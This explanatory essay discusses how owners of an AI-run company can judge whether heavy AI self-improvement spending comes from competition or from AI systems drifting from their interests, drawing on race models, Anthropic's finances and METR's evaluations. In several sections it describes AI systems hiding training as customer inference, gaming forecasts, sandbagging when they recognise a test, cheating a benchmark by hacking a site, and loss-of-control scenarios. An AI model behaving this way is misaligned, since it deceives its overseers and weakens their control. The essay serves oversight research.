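Human-run AI companies also rely on future benefits. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), most of their funding comes from investors who expect future returns, not from current revenue. Amodei gave Patel a hypothetical example in which a company loses money despite making good investments. A model that cost $1 billion to train earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, but the company is already spending $10 billion on the next model.

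Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI earned about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025, and spent about $4 billion on inference. That left about $2 billion of gross profit, compared with about $5 billion spent on research and development in the four months before the release. On these figures, GPT-5 didn't repay its development before OpenAI replaced it.

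The comparison depends on which research counts. Sevilla and colleagues left out work on earlier reasoning models that probably contributed to GPT-5, and they noted that research for GPT-5 would also help its successors. In March, they raised their estimate of inference costs after new information came in. Still, the claim could be checked, unlike a promise that research will pay off eventually, because it concerned a particular model with a start and an end date.

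### Forecasts recorded in advance

Principals can make the organization's promises testable by requiring a written forecast before each large project. It should state:

- what the project will cost
- which measure of commissioned output will change, by how much and by what date
- how likely that result is
- what the organization expects to happen without the project

The principals, or someone they appoint, should keep the original forecast so that the AI systems can't revise it. The forecast should also include expected demand, since a planner that saves 10 cents a parcel pays off only if there are enough parcels.

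Suppose ten past projects were expected to save an average of 3 percent but saved only 1 percent. The owners should then divide the next savings estimate by three. If the AI systems propose an $8 million project and estimate that it will save $12 million, the owners should expect it to save about $4 million and reject it. The average has to include abandoned projects, or the organization could improve its record by dropping the failures.

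This requirement also discourages exaggeration. A high forecast helps to win money now, but missing it reduces the weight given to later forecasts. A cautious forecast is easy to meet but justifies less spending.

The owners could estimate $a$ directly by running a trial in which a new planner runs half the depots, chosen at random, and the old planner runs the rest. If the new planner took twice as much compute to train and its depots produce 11 percent more value, $a$ is about 0.15. Someone outside the organization should choose the depots, measure the results, and check that the old planner performs as well as it did before the trial. Otherwise, the organization's AI systems could inflate the estimate by letting the old planner perform badly.

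The owners should also choose the horizon, the period over which they count a project's savings, before they see any proposals. Suppose the $10 million general training run will save $1 million a quarter for as long as the company uses the model. The run loses $2 million over two years but gains $2 million over three, so the AI systems would pick three years if they could choose. A fixed horizon will make the owners reject some projects that would have paid off later, so they may want a small, separate budget for long-term work. That would let them gamble knowingly and limit what they can lose.

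### When the owners' best level is too high for others

Even an accurate forecast covers only what the owners gain. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and deliveries are worth $100 million a quarter. If the company cuts its improvement share from 30 percent, the best level for the owners, to 25 percent, it spends $3.5 million less on improvement and loses only about $0.6 million of output. If that $3.5 million of improvement would cause more than $0.6 million of expected harm to other people, 30 percent is too high when that harm is counted.

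The argument doesn't depend on these figures. At the level of improvement spending that is best for the owners, the last dollar would have earned as much serving customers, so a small cut costs them almost nothing. If harm to others rises with improvement spending, some cut is therefore worth making. Benefits to others, such as methods that competitors can copy, are a reason to spend more. Liability could make the owners take ordinary harm into account, but no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe.

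*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the catastrophic case, in which people permanently lose control of AI. An AI developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in research that makes models more capable, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. The paper assumes a 75 percent chance that people lose control during the 18 months it takes to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. The 75 percent figure comes from another group's worked example and is not an estimate.

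If the developer raises the safety share to about 15 percent and takes the compute from customers, the chance falls to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if it does more of the safety work early with the same loss to customers. Taking compute from capability research instead delays better models, which gives safety research more time but also prolongs the danger from existing models. Near the starting point, Gan finds that this involves a smaller loss than taking compute from customers when capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. That conclusion is fragile because Tom's Hardware puts the minimum at 66 percent when free access is also excluded, just above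 the threshold, and that figure still includes safety research and ordinary internal use.

Gan's regulator limits what customers lose and then minimizes the danger, so the model can be used to compare ways to pay for safety but not to decide how much danger is acceptable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the US government require AI companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable, compared with the roughly two-thirds that Anthropic spends on research and internal use. IFP, a US policy institute, instead proposes giving companies an incentive to move resources to new applications or to safety if automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Neither proposal would have much effect on a delivery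 company that fine-tunes a route planner, since the danger comes from the most capable models.

A fixed percentage cap is also a poor way to limit danger. The AI Futures Project concedes that such a cap slows progress most while models are still fairly weak, when the extra time is least useful. The cap also becomes less effective as compute grows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that a developer's compute quadruples every year. A research path that would take half of the developer's compute now would take only one-eighth if it started a year later. A share that outsiders could accept this year might therefore be four times too high the next.

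## Competition as an innocent explanation for high spending

If the delivery company's owners ask why its AI systems spend so much on improving themselves, the systems will probably cite competition from a rival, and that could well be true. Suppose the company has one rival, and each company can either keep improving its models or leave them as they are. If neither improves them, each earns $20 million a quarter. If both do, each earns $10 million, because most of the gain goes to customers through lower prices. If only one does, it wins customers and earns $25 million, while the other earns $2 million.

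A carrier earns more by improving its AI systems whatever its rival does. It earns $25 million instead of $20 million if the rival doesn't improve its own, and $10 million instead of $2 million if the rival does. AI systems that cared only about their owners' profit would therefore choose to improve, although both carriers' owners would be richer if neither carrier did. On this account, spending a high share on self-improvement is a sign of loyalty, and an organization that spent less would be failing its owners.

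Competition is the most serious challenge to the premise that a faithful organization would buy less capability than a drifted one. With a rival, the return on improvement includes business taken from that rival, so the share of spending that is best for the owners can rise even if the industry as a whole delivers no more parcels.

### What models of innovation races predict

Economists worked out this logic long before AI companies existed. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modeled firms racing for a single prize of value $V$. Each firm pays for its research at the start, a bigger payment gives it a higher rate of success per year, and the first to succeed takes the prize. If $h$ is a firm's own success rate, $q$ is its rivals' combined rate and $r$ is the discount rate, the prize is worth

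$$V \times \frac{h}{r + h + q}$$

to the firm on average. Society doesn't care which firm wins, so for society the top of the fraction is $h + q$. Comparing the two shows that a small increase in $h$ is worth $(r+q)/r$ times as much to the firm as to society. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a combined rate of 40 percent for the rivals, research that is worth $1 to society is worth $5 to the firm. The other $4 is the rivals' loss.

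That calculation assumes the winner collects the whole benefit. If customers and imitators gain too, the gap narrows. If the total benefit is five times the prize, the firm's incentive is exactly right. At a higher multiple, the firm spends too little. So firms acting for their owners can spend more than is best for everyone, but a race alone doesn't prove that they do.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model. Firms pay for research year by year until one of them wins, instead of paying up front. In Loury's model, an extra rival makes each firm spend less, because the firm is less likely to recover its money. When firms pay yearly, an extra rival makes each of them spend more, because a firm that expects less from a long race has more reason to end it quickly.

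AI developers face both upfront and ongoing costs. A ten-year chip contract resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, while the developer can revise each week how it divides the chips between research and customers. More rivals might therefore lead a faithful developer to sign smaller contracts but give research a larger share of the chips it has.

*Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) analyzes research that lowers production costs. It finds that each firm may cut its costs by less than would be best for society while the industry as a whole spends too much, because firms pay separately for the same discoveries. For example, five carriers might each spend $10 million training nearly the same planner. No single carrier's accounts would show the waste, but together they would spend $50 million and might all end up with a worse planner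 than one shared $20 million run would have produced.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition can become dangerous. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Teams take fewer precautions when they hate losing to each other and when skill matters little compared with cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the danger. So does knowing how far along everyone is, because a team that is slightly behind can then tell how much caution it would have to drop to catch up. In a race like this, an organization's principals may see safety spending shrink before they see training spending grow.

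### How long a lead lasts

In AI, unlike in Loury's race, the winner soon has to race again. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that even the open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers that a company whose capabilities stayed fixed would struggle to keep its advantage. It would have to build better models or do better at something else, such as integrating its product with customers' other software.

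Falling prices also suggest that competition pushes developers to keep improving their AI. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. If a developer stopped improving its models, others would soon sell equivalent ones for much less. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. However, part of that revenue came from customers moving from one Claude model to the next, which they might do even if Anthropic had no rivals.

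The third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how falling behind competitors affects revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 to 45 percent, which thezvi connects to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, while noting claims that the slowdown was partly seasonal. With growth still at 45 percent, Anthropic was far from losing its business. Customers whom it counts in its retention figure spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Observer. But 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months came from usage-based charges, and customers who pay this way can leave quickly. Some have already moved part of their work. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

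This is good evidence that an AI developer has to keep improving its models, but much weaker evidence about how much it has to spend. Nobody has observed what would have happened to Anthropic's customers if it had spent half of its compute on research instead of roughly two-thirds.

The same facts strengthen the case for a delivery company to rent its planner, since it can switch vendors whenever another model becomes the best. Competition forces the company to have a good planner, but not to build its own.

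### What Anthropic says about its rivals

Anthropic's prospectus gives the competitive explanation, according to thezvi, who reads it as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. In the same reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does.

These are a critic's paraphrases, and the wording that others quote is more guarded. The prospectus warns that Anthropic's precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, according to Yeni Şafak. This warning is about relative speed, not about the business failing. Anthropic refuses most plainly to act alone in a different document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The policy lists demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that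 "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", as Zinner (2026) quotes it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued.

Such statements are weak evidence about motive. The finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of. A company that wants investors to pay for better models also has a reason to describe those models as necessary. AI systems that had drifted would give the same explanation as faithful ones, so hearing it should hardly change the principals' estimate of whether their systems have drifted.

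Behavior is more informative, but not decisive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked the industry to slow down. A carrier in the two-carrier example would do the same, improving its models while asking for an agreement under which neither carrier does. But a company that enjoyed the race and wanted credit for caution would also behave this way.

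### How much competition weakens the evidence

Suppose principals start with a 5 percent chance that their organization has drifted, and then learn that it spends more than half of its compute on self-improvement. They expect to see this in 90 percent of drifted organizations. If strong rivals would push 60 percent of faithful organizations above half as well, the probability of drift becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 0.07$$

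The result depends almost entirely on how often faithful organizations would show such a share:

| Situation | Faithful organizations with a share above half | Probability of drift after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals | 60% | 7% |
| Strong rivals or none, equally likely | 35% | 12% |
| No rivals | 10% | 32% |

The percentages are invented, but other plausible choices would give the same pattern. Anyone who convinces the principals that rivals are strong can lower their suspicion from 32 percent to 7 percent without any change in spending. Principals should therefore learn about the competition from customers and outside analysts rather than from the AI systems whose budget depends on the answer.

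In a competitive industry, a low share would be stronger evidence than a high one. A share below half, which 40 percent of faithful organizations but only 10 percent of drifted ones would have, lowers the probability of drift from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. This assumes that 90 percent of drifted organizations spend at least half. If Salib is right that an AI would hesitate to build a successor it can't align, that figure is too high. If it were 60 percent, the same as for faithful organizations, the share would not be evidence either way.

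### Tests that could separate the explanations

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A faithful organization should spend more when rivals release better models or take its customers, while a drifted one has no reason of its own to time its spending this way. But leading models come out so often that almost any increase will closely follow a release. The AI systems could also learn to wait for a rival's announcement before asking for money.

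The owners can make the test harder to game by asking for a spending rule in advance. The delivery company might say it will spend an extra $2 million a quarter for each percentage point of customers it loses to a carrier with a better planner. If it later asks for $6 million after losing one point, competition explains only a third of the request. The rule should cover how the company uses the chips it already has, because a faithful firm in Loury's model has a reason to cut its up-front commitments when more rivals appear.

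A fall in competition is more revealing than a rise. Suppose a retailer that sends 60 percent of the company's parcels signs an exclusive three-year contract. A faithful company then has less to fear from its rival and should cut back spending on its own AI until the renewal approaches. Say that spending would stay high in 80 percent of drifted organizations and 20 percent of faithful ones. If it stays high, the estimated probability of drift rises from 7 percent to about 24 percent. If it falls, the estimate drops to about 2 percent. Principals should exclude from this test any spending that the company couldn't have stopped, such as rent on a long chip lease.

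Anthropic's position on slowing down implies a similar test. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down and did so, fear of falling behind would no longer explain why any of them spent a high share on improving its own AI systems.

Competition can't explain high spending on self-improvement in an organization without rivals. A benefits ministry can't lose its claimants to another ministry, so if its AI systems spend most of their compute on improving themselves, they need some other reason, which might be a large backlog of claims. A private monopoly is harder to judge. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, because the new product partly replaces sales it already has. But Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may invest heavily to keep a newcomer from developing the new product first. The owners of a monopoly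 should therefore ask for evidence of an actual newcomer, such as customers who have received offers from one.

Unprompted disclosure is the hardest test for outsiders to use. An organization with an innocent reason for its spending would in principle volunteer the figures, but the law determines much of what companies publish and when. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was blank in its first confidential filing, in five amendments and in the public version of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in a week later. Changes like this often follow questions from regulators, but they can also result from new business or the company's own choice, and readers of the filing can't tell which it was. Similarly, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met one of its own thresholds for the pace of AI progress, and Zinner found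 no separate announcement.

An organization can also have an honest reason for silence. Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat. *Racing to the Precipice* gives that concern some support, because teams in its model take more risks when they know one another's progress. But the concern does not justify withholding the figures from the organization's own principals or from an auditor bound to secrecy. Principals can also apply the test properly, because they know what they asked for and what they had received before they asked.

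### When nobody has drifted and people still lose

Competition lowers the probability of drift, but loyal AI systems may not make people outside the company any safer. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. That could happen even if every model at Anthropic did exactly what its managers wanted.

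*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover or an AI that seeks power. According to the paper, companies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, even as people gradually lose the means to reverse the process.

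Andrew Critch gave a more concrete version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management because those that do so grow faster. They begin to trade mostly with each other, one supplying materials, another machines and another transport, until the network can sustain itself without human workers or customers. It keeps expanding and eventually uses up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Removing any one company would change little, because another would take its place.

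The self-improvement share could give no sign that AI-run firms were working mostly for each other. Suppose that in ten years 80 percent of the delivery company's parcels travel from one AI-run firm to another. Planning their routes counts as external inference, so the company's share could be modest even if hardly any of its work reached a person. Owners who worry about Critch's network would need to record who finally uses the output.

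If the AI systems are faithful, their owners receive the profits and can order a halt when the network stops doing people any good, but this is enough only when there is a single owner with no competitors. An owner who has a rival and orders a halt earns $2 million instead of $10 million, and the network continues. Ownership also offers little to people who own no shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors may therefore accept a loss for others' sake, but rivals can still take its customers.

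The benefits of competition are also a fair objection to calling all racing wasteful. Customers have gained a great deal from a 97 percent fall in prices, and if the gains to others are large enough, the firms in Loury's model spend too little on research. These benefits don't settle whether racing in AI is wasteful, because prices leave out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and the harms in Critch's story fall on everyone.

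In the race models, one company's restraint delays the next major advance, contrary to Kaplan's reply that it achieves nothing. If four equal developers together take a year on average to reach that advance, and one drops out while the others carry on as before, the average wait rises to a year and four months. The value of the delay depends on who dropped out. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, losing the most careful team makes a careless one more likely to win. Kaplan's argument is therefore stronger for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, though every developer has reason to believe that about itself.

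The cause of the spending still matters because it determines the remedy. If the delivery company's AI systems have drifted, the owners can replace them or take away their control of the budget. If competition from the rival is the cause, new AI systems or human managers would face the same choice between $10 million and $2 million and spend just as much. Only a limit that also binds the rival would reduce the spending, and it would have to come from a regulator or an agreement that competition law permits.

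## Measuring growth in capability instead of spending

Whether competition or drift explains the delivery company's spending on improving its AI systems, the owners first need to know how much it spends. Most of their information comes from records that those same systems keep. The owners could rely less on these records by having outsiders test the systems every quarter, then checking whether capability is growing faster than the declared spending would predict.

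An agent can hide a training job by tagging it as customer inference, but the better model is harder to hide because the company has to use it to benefit from the training. Testing also detects efficiency gains, which can raise capability without more spending. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If the delivery company achieved the same speedup in its $10 million general training run, it would get 33 times as much training for the same money, but its narrow share would still be 20 percent.

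### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the system may need only minutes to do them.

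METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the AI system tools and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

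where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and METR had too few failures to tell where its limit was. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put the horizon at 16 hours or more and posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

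METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

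### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one test eventually becomes too easy, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. The method gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, then finds the values that best fit all the known scores:

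$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, at 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

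*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a one-point gain on a capability scale doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, gaining points twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean that progress has doubled. Principals can partly avoid this problem by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain, since compute has a natural unit.

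### How much efficiency improves in a year

Principals need to know how much growth normally comes from efficiency gains before they treat unexplained growth as suspicious. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a fixed budget would have bought 1.8 to 5.3 times as much training each year as the year before. The NanoGPT speedrun's 33-fold gain over roughly two years averaged almost sixfold a year, but it was on a very small model that many people were trying to speed up.

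These gains can be cheap. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup in the contest cost about $2,500 of human work. At that price, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, less than 1 percent of the delivery company's narrow count. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to find further speedups. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. These agents weren't clearly better value than people, though newer ones may be.

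### Finding the growth that spending can't explain

When growth has several causes, economists typically estimate how much extra output the added workers and machines should have produced and treat the rest as a residual, as Robert Solow did for the US economy in 1957. The delivery company's owners can do the same with growth in capability.

They would hire outsiders to keep a fixed set of tasks, some public and some secret. Publishing some tasks lets the company dispute bad questions, and keeping the rest secret stops it from training on their answers. If scores rise much faster on the public tasks than on the secret ones, the company has probably trained on the public answers. Each quarter, the outsiders run the set on the strongest system in internal use, with all its tools. They should pick that system themselves from the model tags in the compute ledger, because the company might otherwise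 give them the version its customers get.

Suppose the score rises by 10 points in a quarter. In earlier quarters, doubling the compute behind the company's own model added about 5 points. According to the ledger, the new model took 1.5 times as much compute as the last one, so declared spending predicts a rise of

$$5 \times \log_2 1.5 \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

The company has also started renting a vendor's model for difficult negotiations. When the outsiders repeat the tests with that model switched off, the score is 2 points lower.

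| Part of the growth | Points |
|---|---|
| Predicted from declared compute | 3 |
| Bought from a vendor | 2 |
| Unexplained | 5 |
| Total measured | 10 |

At the rates Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency gains would normally add 1 to 3 points a quarter. That leaves 2 to 4 points unexplained. If undeclared training produced them, the new model took about 1.3 to 1.7 times the compute the company declared.

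One quarter's result is weak evidence. If each test score has a standard error of 1 point, the measured growth could easily be wrong by almost 3 points in either direction, which could explain most or all of those 2 to 4 points. But this error doesn't build up over a year, because annual growth depends only on the first and last scores. A gap that persisted for four quarters would total 8 to 16 points, with the same error of about 3.

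The prediction's figure of 5 points per doubling comes from the company's past results, so if the company has always hidden a steady fraction of its training, the prediction already includes the benefit. The remainder would then show only an increase in that fraction. Principals should therefore compare the 5 points with what other developers get from a doubling.

### The assessment at Anthropic

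METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest real example. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

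METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's reasoning that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80 percent of the speedup came from using AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

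Anthropic uses a similar test for its own safety commitments. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company passes a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than compute or other inputs.

A similar speedup elsewhere can have a different explanation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well the company's models predict the next token before any later training, using a score called log-perplexity, where lower is better. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, with a steep improvement in 2026. OpenAI attributes that improvement mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. Principals can therefore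 infer from a large remainder that their prediction is missing something, but they need other evidence to find out what.

METR's work is also a reason to test systems that customers can't buy. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

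An organization's own estimate of its speedup can't replace testing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the risks of automated research.

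### Systems that recognize a test

Human testers can replace tasks that have become too easy, as METR has done, provided they run the old and new tasks on the same system at least once to link the scores. Replacing tasks is expensive because each new one takes days of paid work by skilled people. Running the tests is quicker. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, so quarterly testing is practical.

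A system that detects it is being tested is much harder to deal with. Researchers have found statements in leading models' reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. In experiments, some models have deliberately scored lower after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training. An AI-run organization that wanted to hide its growth would have a reason to score low deliberately, and scoring 5 points too low could make the unexplained part of the example disappear.

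Scores can also overstate capability if an AI system cheats. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Principals can make deliberate underperformance harder by mixing test tasks into ordinary work without telling the system. They can also compare its results on the tests with its results on real work. If the delivery company's system settles 90 percent of real disputes with suppliers but only 60 percent of similar ones in the test, it may be underperforming on purpose.

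A prediction score like OpenAI's may be harder to fake because the model can't reason before it answers, but it misses a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports very similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made the later model far more capable. Comparing scores between companies requires the same test text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. Microsoft met both conditions when it reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test set.

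### Capabilities the tests omit

Most tests use tasks that a program can score, because those are the easiest to run, but real work is often messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents succeeded at an estimated 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, compared with 16 hours or more for a model METR tested months earlier. The two figures use different tasks and ways of estimating human time, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reasonably concludes that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice.

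The overstatement affects measured growth only if it changes over time, which it may, because developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR's tasks involve no dealings with other agents and seldom punish mistakes. Running a delivery company consists largely of such dealings, and the tests may omit the capabilities that would worry owners most, such as persuading them to approve a budget. The outsiders would need to test these capabilities and pay people to grade the results, which is slower and less consistent than automatic scoring.

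The owners may also have asked for some of the growth, as when they commission a better route planner and its scores rise. The outsiders should therefore divide the tasks beforehand into those the owners asked the company to improve and those they didn't. Suppose scores rise by 4 points on route planning and 14 on writing training code. General training usually improves both, so the gain in writing training code doesn't prove drift, but the owners have good reason to ask why the larger gain is in work they didn't request.

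### What embedded evaluators can see so far

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has gone further and, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without knowing a model's architecture, an evaluator would find it harder to calculate how much compute its training should have needed.

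Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

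OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to check whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
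- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi argues that this falls well short of the pledge, since the evaluators have no access to internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the four projects measures how fast capability is growing or where OpenAI's compute goes.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's speedup came closer to that, but it began before the pledge and, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced, is separate from it. After seeing internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. Readers of the public report couldn't have known that, so principals of an AI-run organization should choose and pay the evaluators themselves.

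### Checking the ledger against the tests

Chan and colleagues, who proposed the compute breakdown, argue that no single metric is enough and that several can offset each other's weaknesses. Capability tests and spending records complement each other well when different people produce them and the owners decide in advance how to relate compute to test scores. Comparisons between the two also have to account for the delay between paying for training and having the model.

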